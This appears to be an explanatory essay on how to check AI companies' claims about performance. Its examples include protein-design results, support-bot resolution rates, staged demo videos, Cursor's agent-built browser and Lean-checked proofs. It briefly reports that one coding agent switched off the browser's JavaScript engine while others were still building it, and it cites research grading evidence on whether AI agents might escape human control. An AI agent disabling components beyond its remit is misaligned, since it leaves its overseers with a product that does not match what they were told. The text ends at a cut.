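# Checking AI companies' own claims about deployment and performance

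## What companies claim and what makes a claim checkable

Companies that build AI systems publish figures about them, such as how many customer questions a chatbot settles without staff, how far a self-driving car travels between crashes, or how many hours a coding tool saves a programmer. The figures appear in press releases, blog posts, videos and presentations to investors. A *deployment claim* is a company's statement about how its AI system performs or is used outside the AI developer's own laboratory. Buyers, investors and governments act on such claims, often with only the company's word as evidence. Checking a claim means working out exactly what the company asserts, what evidence exists, and whether the evidence supports the claim.

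OpenAI announced new protein-design results on 24 November 2026 in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. A Japanese news report, らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), quotes the company in English as saying that its models "can design new protein shapes" and also reports its claim that they can design the order of the amino acids in each protein, using only reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind five target proteins, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates for testing. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their target.

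"Can design proteins" and "about 11% of designs bound their targets" are both true descriptions of the same work, but "can" has no *denominator*, the total that a rate is taken over. A single success makes it true, however many designs fail. OpenAI's summary reports evidence of binding "across five targets", which is closer to "can" than to 11% because a target counts once any design binds it. With 322 designs and five targets, each target got about 64 attempts on average. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance, the probability of at least one hit on a given target would be 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%. At a 3% chance it would still be about 86%. Designs for the same target resemble each other, so assuming independence is generous, but hits on all five targets are still roughly what we should expect from an 11% success rate.

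Anthropic made a similar claim in August. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude models designed proteins that bound 14 of 15 targets. According to Anthropic's technical report, 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets, as did 49% of the designs that Claude had ranked first. The 27% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2's 11%, because the targets were different and Claude ran existing specialist design programs, whereas GPT-6.2 had to come up with the shapes itself.

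An earlier claim, from February, is shorter and less precise. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced "a 40% reduction in protein production cost", achieved in an automated laboratory with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The summary line doesn't specify the baseline, which could be the cheapest published method, Ginkgo's own previous cost or a commercial kit, and the size of the achievement depends on which it is. The summary line also leaves out the title's term "cell-free", which means that the proteins are made without living cells.

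### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Trying the product, which works for most goods, is a poor way to check a claim about an AI system's record, because that record sits in logs on the company's servers or its customers'. Someone who chats with a support bot ten times sees ten conversations, while the claim covers millions. Only whoever stores those conversations can see the failures among them. There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy, since the logs contain customers' private messages, but it still makes the claim hard to check.

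The company also chooses the metric and can later redefine it. In the summer of 2026, the software company Intercom changed the "resolution rate" for its support bot Fin to exclude conversations in which the bot was active but never had an opportunity to answer. In Intercom's illustration, a business has 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin is active in 750, has a chance to answer in 500, and resolves 250. The resolution rate is 33% under the old definition (250 of 750) and 50% under the new one (250 of 500), though the service is the same. Intercom published the formulas and kept a separate "automation rate" of 25% (250 of 1,000), so anyone can follow the change. If a company quoted only the resolution rate before and after such a change, its bot would appear to have improved by half.

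Products also change, so a test may not describe what customers use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside group's tests of an OpenAI model for knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. The testers had a "representative launch candidate", with OpenAI's filters for hazardous biological questions switched off. This was the right setup for measuring the model's knowledge, but the results don't describe the exact model that customers got or the filtered service around it. By August OpenAI was issuing an update to GPT-5.6, so the June results are limited evidence about the updated system.

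Test settings matter even when the model version is fixed. In the documentation for that update, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning setting, which the vast majority of people use, and capability tests at the highest, to find an upper bound. Both choices are defensible, but a reader can't combine the two scores to describe one configuration, because OpenAI did not run both kinds of test at the same setting.

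### What a checkable claim states

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* treats any measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For a support bot, that might be the share (amount) of solved problems (concept) among all queries in one month (population), with each query being an instance. A company's claim needs more detail, because the company is selling something and the system may change by the next month. Nine items cover most of what a reader needs to check a claim: the system and its version, the task, the setting, the human involvement, the metric, the denominator, the baseline, the period, and who measured.

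The protein announcements show why a claim should first specify the model version and the task. OpenAI's headline refers to "GPT-6 models", but the laboratory test of new binders used designs from GPT-6.2. The company's best result on MotifBench, a *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for designing proteins around a required structural feature, came from an internal research model. As 凤凰网 reports, 43.7% of that model's designs met the benchmark's requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialist protein-design program, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A customer reading that GPT-6 beats the specialists would be reading about a model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-6 models had a different task in a second round of laboratory work, redesigning parts of existing antibodies. In that round, 128 of 182 new sequences for nanobodies (small antibody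 fragments) bound, or 70%, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies still bound their targets, or 66%. "GPT-6's success rate at protein design" could therefore mean 11%, 66% or 70%, depending on the task.

The *setting* is the conditions of the run, including tools, time and computing power. Anthropic describes it fairly thoroughly. When Claude worked on all its targets at once, it had 48 hours, internet access, and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. A university group without those resources would probably not get the same results.

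Anthropic describes human involvement in the run as minimal and says that, after the start, people approved network requests, fixed infrastructure and ordered the finished designs from the laboratories. A careful reader might dispute that description, because the run began from a prompt into which Anthropic's staff had written the working knowledge of such a campaign, and that expertise is human involvement too. The prompt was roughly 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about the length of a short book. Anthropic published it, so outsiders can judge how much credit that expertise deserves.

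The metric in both announcements is binding, which varies in strength, and a useful drug generally needs to bind tightly. Anthropic reports binding 14 of 15 targets, and it counts three weak binders to one especially awkward target as successes. The same post separately reports tight binders for at least six targets, and a drug company would care more about that figure.

A denominator can shrink for good reasons, but it still needs checking. Anthropic started with 16 targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two outside laboratories that tested the designs, excluded one because the measurements were of low quality, which leaves 15. The other laboratory, Twist Bioscience, gives the number of designs it tested as 1,260, not 1,320, in *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. It calls all of them "protein binders", although nearly three quarters of the designs in the campaign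 did not bind. None of this suggests anything improper, but even a well-documented result can have several totals, so anyone quoting a percentage should state which one it uses.

A *baseline* is what the system is compared with. OpenAI's 10.9% is below the 19% reported in the original RFdiffusion paper, but within the 10 to 15% that Anthropic calls typical of protein-design campaigns, based on its analysis of a public database. On one target, Anthropic compares a 40% hit rate for Claude with 3.7% among entrants in an earlier design competition. Each of these comparisons mixes different targets, laboratories or levels of contestant skill, so the ratio between two such numbers is at best a rough guide.

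The period a claim covers matters most for products in continuous use. Intercom can supply Fin's redefined rates only from 1 October 2025 onward, and it does not recompute older trends. A chart that spans a change of definition needs a note marking the change.

The last consideration is who measured the result. A *first-party result* is one that a company measures and publishes about its own system, while a *third-party result* is measured by someone else. Anthropic's binding data fall between the two. Two outside laboratories made and tested every design, but Anthropic chose the laboratories, the targets and how to present the results. It also released the prompts and the data, so outsiders can recompute the percentages. OpenAI worked with an outside protein company, Onava, which is better than having no partner, though a project partner has an interest in the outcome.

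These omissions also occur outside marketing departments. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a review that drew 730 recommended practices from 52 studies on AI evaluation, and the studies agree that communication and reporting are weak.

### A support bot that "resolves 80% of queries"

Suppose a company advertises a customer-service bot with that line. A business using the bot receives 10,000 queries in one month. Of these, 5,000 reach the bot, and the rest go straight to staff. The bot closes 4,000 without transferring the customer to a person. Within a week, 1,000 of those 4,000 customers come back.

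| What counts as resolved | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 closed without transfer | 5,000 that reached the bot | 80% |
| 3,000 closed, customer did not return within a week | 5,000 that reached the bot | 60% |
| 4,000 closed without transfer | 10,000 received | 40% |
| 3,000 closed, customer did not return within a week | 10,000 received | 30% |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the advertiser will choose 80%. A manager deciding how many staff to keep needs a figure nearer 30%, because the other 7,000 queries either went to people or came back. Sending all 10,000 queries to the bot would not necessarily resolve 8,000 of them, because businesses tend to give bots the easy questions, and this one may well fail on the 5,000 that went to staff.

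The 60% isn't the true rate either. Some of the 1,000 returning customers had a new question, and some of the 3,000 who stayed away had given up, telephoned, or bought from someone else, so nobody can tell from these figures how many people had their problem solved. The figures also lack a baseline. A quarter of the customers whose queries the bot closed came back within a week, but if a quarter of those served by human staff also come back, the bot has done no worse.

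Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* calls a resolution "confirmed" when the customer replies with something like thanks, and "assumed" when the customer leaves without asking for a person or complaining. Both count toward the resolution rate. Intercom also offers a stricter check, the recontact rate, which counts customers who start a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours, but it misses a customer who comes back on the fifth day. The deflection rate is looser than the resolution rate because it includes people who left after reacting badly to the bot's last answer, so a business that presents its deflection rate as a resolution rate is counting some dissatisfied customers as resolved.

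The figure that looks safest, resolutions over all conversations, can still be too high if the vendor's software doesn't record every conversation. Intercom tells customers that if their automation rate exactly equals their resolution rate, it may not be seeing all of their support traffic. In the example above, a vendor whose software never received the 5,000 queries that went straight to staff would in good faith report 80% on both measures.

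A checkable version of the advertisement could fit in a footnote. It would state that in May 2026, version 4 of the bot answered billing and delivery questions by chat for one retailer, with no employee editing its replies. Of the 10,000 queries received, 5,000 went to the bot, and it closed 4,000 of them. Within seven days, 1,000 of the customers whose queries it had closed wrote again. The footnote would add that the retailer counted these from its own logs, and would give the return rate for human staff handling similar questions.

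### False, misleading, vague and unverifiable claims

When people call a company's figure false, it is usually misleading instead. For example, one vendor's claim that its bot "resolves 80% of queries" is accurate for the 5,000 queries that reached the bot, but most readers will take it to cover all 10,000 that the customer received. The claim would be false if the vendor had written "resolves 80% of all the queries our customer receives", because the customer's records show that the bot resolved at most 40% of them.

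A claim is vague if no fact could settle it. In July 2023, a business trying out Fin asked on Intercom's forum whether the marketing line "Resolve 50% of your support questions instantly" meant that 50% was the average a customer should see (*What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?*, 2023). The business was setting its support goals for the quarter and could find nothing about this in the help pages. The line could equally have meant an average, a best case or a target, so a customer with a 20% resolution rate could not have shown that it was wrong.

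A claim can be precise and still be impossible for outsiders to check. An earlier OpenAI model for biology, built with the longevity company Retro Biosciences, reportedly improved two proteins used in cell rejuvenation by up to 50 times. The Decoder pointed out at the time that outside scientists could not verify this until the two companies published their research, and that the model was not available to the public. It added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put $180 million into Retro. The figure might have been right, but the people who knew had a financial interest in it.

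False, misleading, unverifiable and vague claims each call for a different response. A critic can refute a false claim with contradicting data. Showing that a claim is misleading requires evidence of what readers take it to mean, and checking an unverifiable claim requires access to the information behind it. If a claim is vague, the only useful response is to ask the company what it meant.

Claims can also be *express* (stated in the words themselves) or *implied* (what a reasonable reader takes away from the words, perhaps with help from a picture or headline). "Resolves 80% of queries" expressly gives a rate, and it implies that the customers were helped and that the buyer can manage with far fewer staff. Misleading advertisements mostly mislead through implied claims, and US advertising law requires companies to have evidence for both kinds.

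### Fit: whether the evidence matches the claim

Even when a company reports honest numbers and defines its terms, its evidence may not measure what it claims. The clearest treatment of this problem for non-specialists is *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its approach is to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

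How checkable a claim is depends largely on whether it is about a *criterion* or a *construct*. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. A construct is an abstraction, such as intelligence, that a tester can measure only indirectly. High accuracy at arithmetic is good evidence that a model will work as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more supporting evidence the company should provide.

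The brief breaks the matching step into five questions, which come from the theory of educational and psychological testing:

- Does the test cover all the relevant cases (content validity)?
- Does it agree with some standard already known to be sound (criterion validity)?
- Does it measure the intended abstraction and not something else, such as skill at taking tests (construct validity)?
- Do the results carry over to other settings (external validity)?
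- What happens when people act on the score (consequential validity)?

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their worked example. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates get only 65% right. AI developers have cited GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". Salaudeen and colleagues take three claims that a high score might support and grade each as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficiently supported. They judge the first claim, that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, to be largely supported. The second, that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields, needs more evidence because GPQA has no questions on medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. They judge the third, that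 it has general reasoning abilities, to be largely unsupported. To support it, a developer would have to show, among other things, that GPQA scores correlate with results on other tests of reasoning and carry over to problems outside science, such as logic puzzles.

The brief acknowledges that its grades are a matter of judgement. It credits GPQA with external validity on the ground that results generalise to other graduate-level assessments, but the longer paper behind it, *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), calls the benchmark's generalisability unverified without a comparison to other multiple-choice science tests. The paper's view seems safer, and if it is right, even the modest first claim has a weakness. Other researchers have still found the grading scheme usable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a similar three-step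 scale to studies of whether AI agents might escape human control. To get its top mark on construct validity, a study must have addressed rival explanations, such as a model having memorised the answers.

The most useful idea in the longer paper comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A benchmark's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. A GPQA score that is decent evidence for a narrow claim is bad evidence for a broad one, so when a test fits a claim poorly, the solution is often to narrow the claim rather than change the test.

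In OpenAI's protein work, for example, the evidence almost perfectly fits the statement that "GPT-6.2 produced shapes for small proteins, and after specialist models had added sequences and chosen candidates, 35 of 322 bound". The title of the accompanying preprint, *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology: Beyond Specialized Models*, is a very broad claim about a construct. A laboratory test in which specialised models did part of the work cannot support the words "beyond specialized models". The antibody results and the MotifBench scores help somewhat, but the MotifBench scores are computational and have not yet been tested in a laboratory.

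The support bot has the same problem, though less obviously. The buyer cares whether customers' problems went away, which is a construct. "Resolved" looks like a criterion because a computer can count it, but the count is of conversations that ended without a transfer or a complaint. Recontact rates and customer surveys are also proxies for the construct, and a claim is stronger when several proxies agree than when it rests on one.

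The framework cannot catch a wrong number, because it assumes the measurement is correct and covers only what can be concluded from it. If the company miscounted, left out the bad weeks or made the figure up, a claim that fits the measurement perfectly is still false, and only someone with access to the records can find that out.

### Who checks

Several kinds of outsider try. They differ mainly in what they can make a company hand over.

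- Reporters have no power to compel anything, and rely on documents, current and former employees, customers, and their own trials of the product.
- Financial analysts compare what a company says about users and revenue with its accounts and with outside data such as card spending.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, acts against deceptive advertising and can demand a company's evidence.
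- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell US investors.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports on automated vehicles in the United States and can force recalls.
- The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, rules on disputed advertisements, many of them on a competitor's complaint, and depends on companies to comply voluntarily.
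- Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models themselves, often before release and usually with the developer's cooperation.
- Auditors examine non-public information and end with a stated conclusion, normally under a contract with the company whose claims they are examining.

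## Demonstrations and published results: what they prove

A *demonstration* is a run of a system that its maker has chosen to show, often after staging or editing it. Examples include a video of a car parking itself and a web browser that a company says its AI agents wrote. If the maker is honest, a demonstration proves that the system did the task at least once, under the conditions of that run. This can be important news, because one genuine success refutes anyone who thought the task impossible. But a demonstration, like the word "can" in OpenAI's protein announcement, doesn't give the total number of attempts, so viewers can't tell how often the system succeeds. They also can't tell from it whether the system would work on their own problem or what the run cost.

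### Retakes and cuts

Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly in 20% of its attempts, and its maker films ten attempts and publishes the best one. The probability that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the company has an 89% chance of getting at least one good take. Even much worse robots can star in good videos if the film crew is patient:

| Success rate per attempt | 3 takes | 10 takes | 30 takes | 100 takes |
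|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The table assumes that attempts are independent. If a robot fails on the same sleeve every time, more takes won't produce a success, but the crew could film it with a different shirt.

Suppose a viewer wants to know whether the robot works 90% of the time or 20%. If the company filmed only once, a success is 4.5 times as likely from the better robot, so the video is fairly good evidence. If the company filmed ten times and kept the best take, a good video is almost certain from the better robot and 89% likely from the worse one. The ratio is then only about 1.1, so the video tells the viewer almost nothing about which robot it shows.

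Cuts work like retakes within a single video. If a task has six stages and each works 80% of the time, an uninterrupted run succeeds about 26% of the time. A crew that films each stage separately and repeats the failures needs only seven or eight short takes, on average, for a film without a mistake in it. (Running a benchmark repeatedly and publishing the best score exploits the same arithmetic.)

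### Two older videos

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through city streets, with a caption claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted it with the words "Tesla drives itself". Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* describes testimony about how the video was made, which Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand. Drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016.

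The reported testimony doesn't rule out that the car drove the whole route unaided in the final take. But the car was specially prepared and the route was rehearsed, and Musk presented the film as showing what Teslas in general could do.

Google's December 2023 video introducing its AI model Gemini differed more from the run behind it. A person talks while drawing, shuffling cups and holding up a rubber duck, and Gemini seems to watch and answer in real time. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* explains that the model actually received still images and typed prompts. One prompt included the fact that the duck squeaked when squeezed. In another scene Gemini appears to invent a geography game, but the prompt shown in Chen (2023), *How it's Made*, Google's own account from the same day, contains the rules and a sample round. The prompt for the cup trick gave the right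 answers for two swaps before asking about a third. Chen added that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right", but Google gave no success rate.

Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. That defence covers the wording of Gemini's answers, but the speed and the apparent understanding of live video also impressed viewers. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the video opened with a notice that Google had shortened sequences. Viewers had to open the full description below the video to learn that Google had also reduced the delays, and follow a link to Chen's post to learn how Google had made the video.

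The National Advertising Division (NAD) opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's responses to voice and video, including their speed. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Google agreed to unlist the standalone video and show it only alongside the explanatory post, and that NAD closed the case without ruling on whether the video was misleading. By then nine months had passed and presumably well over a million people had seen the video, since an early BBC report had already counted 1.6 million views.

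### Cursor's browser

Tesla's critics waited years for a witness. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, announced that AI agents had built a web browser, and outsiders found problems within two days because Cursor had published the browser's code.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published on 14 January 2026, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin described giving hundreds of *agents* the goal of "building a web browser from scratch". Agents are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files themselves. Planner agents split up the work, worker agents wrote the code, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code across 1,000 files. Lin included a short clip of the browser's output and a link to the code, but did not say outright that the browser worked.

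Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, made bolder claims on the social network X. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes him as writing that after a week without human intervention, the browser "kind of works". The post drew over 6 million views. Truell also wrote that there were more than three million lines of code, and that the rendering engine (the part that turns a page's code into a picture) was "from-scratch" and included "a custom JS VM" (its own machinery for running JavaScript, the language behind interactive pages). Critics soon tested each of these claims.

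#### The failed builds

On 16 January, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* trying to compile the browser's code into a program that a computer can run. The attempt stopped with 34 errors. The developer then went back through about 100 earlier versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had supplied no build instructions and had not marked any version as working, so nobody could reproduce the clip. The developer conceded that Cursor's post contained no outright lie, because it only implied that the browser worked.

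The failed builds are weaker evidence than they look. Lin later discussed the browser, called FastRender, in an interview with the independent developer Simon Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Lin said that at the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once and making thousands of commits (saved changes) per hour. At 2,000 an hour, 100 commits cover three minutes of work, and the project has nearly 30,000. Lin also said that the system deliberately tolerated small errors, because making every version compile would have slowed the agents down. Such a project could be slightly broken at almost any moment and still be making progress, so embedding-shapes' suspicion that the browser had never compiled goes beyond the evidence. But Cursor had still announced a browser and published a version that strangers couldn't run.

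Wilson Lin replied on the programmers' forum Hacker News that he had added a newer snapshot of the agents' work, which fixed the builds. Simon Willison followed the new build instructions on 19 January and got a working browser window, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own site was legible, with a stray quotation mark repeated in several places. He was impressed, and he took the glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine. But Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla employee cited by Red Hot Cyber, thought it was objectively not a good browser and extremely bloated.

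Willison's test is good evidence about the version of 19 January. It doesn't directly confirm the one that Cursor announced five days earlier.

#### "From scratch"

The dispute over reused code was harder to settle. A Hacker News user called nindalf pointed out that the project's list of dependencies (outside code that a program relies on) included QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, and parsers from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started. The user concluded that FastRender was Servo "with extra steps". Lin answered that the agents had written the page-styling system, several layout methods, the painting code and more, and that the JavaScript machinery was custom and not QuickJS.

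Each side was partly right. The developer of Taffy, a page layout library, confirmed from the code that FastRender used Taffy for two modern layout methods. The older methods seemed to be custom code, similar but not identical to Servo's, though he had not compared them closely. The custom JavaScript machinery existed, but Lin said the agents were developing it inside a copy of his own earlier parser project. It also wasn't running. Users who opened a standard browser test page saw no sign of JavaScript, and Lin confirmed to Willison that one agent had switched it off while others were still working on the engine.

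"From scratch" had no agreed meaning, even inside Cursor. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which components the agents should write themselves, and that the agents had chosen nearly all the dependencies. After the criticism, he suggested that a dependency should be acceptable if other major browsers also use it, and he began removing some that didn't meet that test. The definition is sensible, but Cursor should have settled on it before the announcement.

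The claim "without human intervention" has a similar problem. Lin says that people could stop the agents during a run but not steer them. But before the run, people had spent a lot of time experimenting with prompts, and Lin had contributed his parser. After the complaints, a Hacker News user asked Lin to show what he had done to get the code to compile. If he repaired it by hand, the agents did not build the browser that Willison tried entirely unaided. Goldman's headline, a week after the failed builds, still included "no human help", and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* called the result a working browser with its own rendering engine.

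#### The critic's own browser

embedding-shapes then built a browser too, with one person directing one agent for three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the result was 20,000 lines long, against about 1.6 million for FastRender, and used no third-party Rust packages (Rust is the programming language of both browsers). It did rely on the operating system to draw images and text. Willison ran it on his own site and found everything in the right place except for one missing image.

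In comments on Hacker News, embedding-shapes put the cost at about €19, three days' share of a €200 monthly subscription. Paying per token would have cost far more. One good screenshot isn't enough to show that the browser works well on other sites. In the same thread, a user on an old Windows machine found the rendering "pretty chaotic" on other sites, and embedding-shapes agreed that many sites rendered poorly. The browser doesn't support JavaScript.

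embedding-shapes wanted to show how little Cursor's swarm had achieved, but the experiment also supports Cursor on the underlying capability. Both projects used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and after the second one it is hard to doubt that the model could write a basic browser. What suffered was the suggestion that this took hundreds of agents and millions of lines. Whether agents can do it with nobody guiding them is a separate question, and a browser built with a programmer in charge throughout can't answer it.

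### Proofs that anyone can check

Cursor's critics had the source code, but they still had to build the program, run it and argue about what they saw. Some mathematical results take much less work to verify, because a computer can check what was published.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. Lean flags any gaps in the proof and can list every axiom the proof depends on. Anyone can download the files and repeat the check.

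noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. Nobody has to trust OpenAI about whether the theorems in those files are true, because Lean can check the proofs. The number of attempts it took to find a proof doesn't affect its validity.

All this depends on the company publishing the proof file. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 had spent about 12 hours on a physics problem and produced "a formal proof". OpenAI did not say what kind of proof it was or what language it was in, so Huschenbeth (2026) had to ask other Lean users what this meant in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*. The August release was much better because it included a Lean proof for every result.

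Lean certifies the theorem, but companies usually announce theorems to make claims about their models. To judge those claims, outsiders also need to know whether the result is new, whose ideas it used, how much people helped and what it cost.

### Novelty: the Erdős announcement

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions. Weil deleted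 the post.

The mistake grew as people repeated the claim. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces it to an earlier post by the mathematician Mark Sellke, who had correctly written that the problems were "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". The phrase "found solutions" was also ambiguous, since it can mean finding existing solutions in the literature. The Decoder noted that one of the OpenAI researchers involved had used that phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had actually done.

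Even if GPT-5 had written all ten solutions in Lean and every one had passed the proof checker, Weil's claim would still have been false. Checking novelty requires searching the literature, preferably by specialists and before the announcement. OpenAI seems to have learned this by May 2026, when one of its models produced a result on Erdős's unit distance problem. Mathematicians from several institutions reviewed the result, and nine authors wrote a companion paper. Bloom was one of the reviewers, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

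### Credit and cost: the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can break down was a $1 million Millennium Prize problem. On a press call on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that solutions to the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity (a point where a quantity becomes infinite) in finite time. As The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI had not published the proof, so outsiders could not yet check it. The paper and the Lean files were released later.

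The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the published result as narrower than the announcement. A person has to compare the two, because Lean checks the statement in the file, not the one in the press release. One detail to check is whether an outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize problem allows such a force in a proof of breakdown, but a newspaper reader might well assume there is none.

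The argument over credit began almost at once. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had just posted closely related results with Lean proofs of their own. Scientific American reports that these results concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and that many in the field saw them as a step toward Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's model used an approach from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Buckmaster and Alpöge had also built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme.

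OpenAI says, in an account quoted by Willison, that it started work on 1 September after a rumour that it later realised was related to Buckmaster and Alpöge. This affects what the proof shows about the model's originality, but not the theorem itself. The evidence of originality would be in the prompts and the agents' 2.7 million messages, because the Lean files contain only the finished argument.

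OpenAI was fairly open about cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem and that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents took about 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version, and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across every problem it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that rate, Navier–Stokes accounts for about $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run. OpenAI used more than half the tokens on the other problems, and an estimate of how the model would do on the next open problem should include those attempts.

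### What should come with a demonstration

The number of attempts matters most, and a company can report it with almost no effort, or say that it lost count. Ten successes in ten attempts, with no discarded takes, would rule out a success rate below about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. One success in one attempt would rule out only rates below 5%.

A demonstration video should disclose its edits on screen, next to the footage they affect. Google's note "Sequences shortened throughout" was accurate, but a caption reading "Gemini saw still photographs and typed questions" would have given viewers a much truer impression.

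A statement about human help should cover what people did before, during and after the run. Tesla's engineers mapped the route in advance, and Google's staff wrote out the rules of the game. Help during the run can be invisible on film, as when someone steers a robot remotely from another room.

To check a claim about software, outsiders need the exact version and the commands to build it. embedding-shapes proposed that Cursor's browser should, at a minimum, compile and display a trivial web page. Where a company can't release the system, an unedited log is the best substitute. Logs can also show things that even the person running the system doesn't know. embedding-shapes had put the official web specifications in the project folder for the agent to consult, but suspected that it never opened them, and promised to publish the session logs so that others could find out.

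## Claims that a system works without people

Hidden human help matters more in a product than in a demonstration, because the company has to pay for it on every order or trip. A business that must hire more workers whenever it gains customers is worth less to investors than one that runs on software. Nearly every automated service involves people somewhere, so the claim that a system "works without people" can't sensibly be taken literally. Checking it means finding out which steps people still do.

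People can do the task themselves, as when a worker types in an order that a customer has spoken. They can approve what the system proposes before it acts, or help it when it gets stuck. They can also label data afterwards, marking past decisions as right or wrong so that developers can train a better version. The service doesn't run by itself if staff do the task, but it does if they only label data, because today's customers would get the same result without the labelling. Approval and help are harder to judge, since they may happen on every order or once a month.

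### Automated steps and automated orders

The *automation rate* is the share of tasks that a system completes with no human step. A company can get a much higher figure by counting steps instead. Suppose a shopping service handles 1,000 orders, each with ten steps, such as choosing a size and entering an address, and a person does one step in 700 of them. Software does 9,300 of the 10,000 steps, or 93%, but only 300 orders (30%) go through without a person.

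If people instead did all ten steps of 70 difficult orders and never touched the other 930, 93% of both steps and orders would be automated. From the step figure alone, a reader can tell only that between 30% and 93% of orders are fully automated.

Neither figure measures the amount of labour. Suppose an order takes five minutes by hand, and the one remaining human step takes 20 seconds. The 700 interventions would take about four hours in total, compared with 83 hours to do all 1,000 orders by hand. The service would save 95% of the labour even though most orders still need a person. Its maker could honestly advertise that saving without calling the service fully automated.

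### Nate

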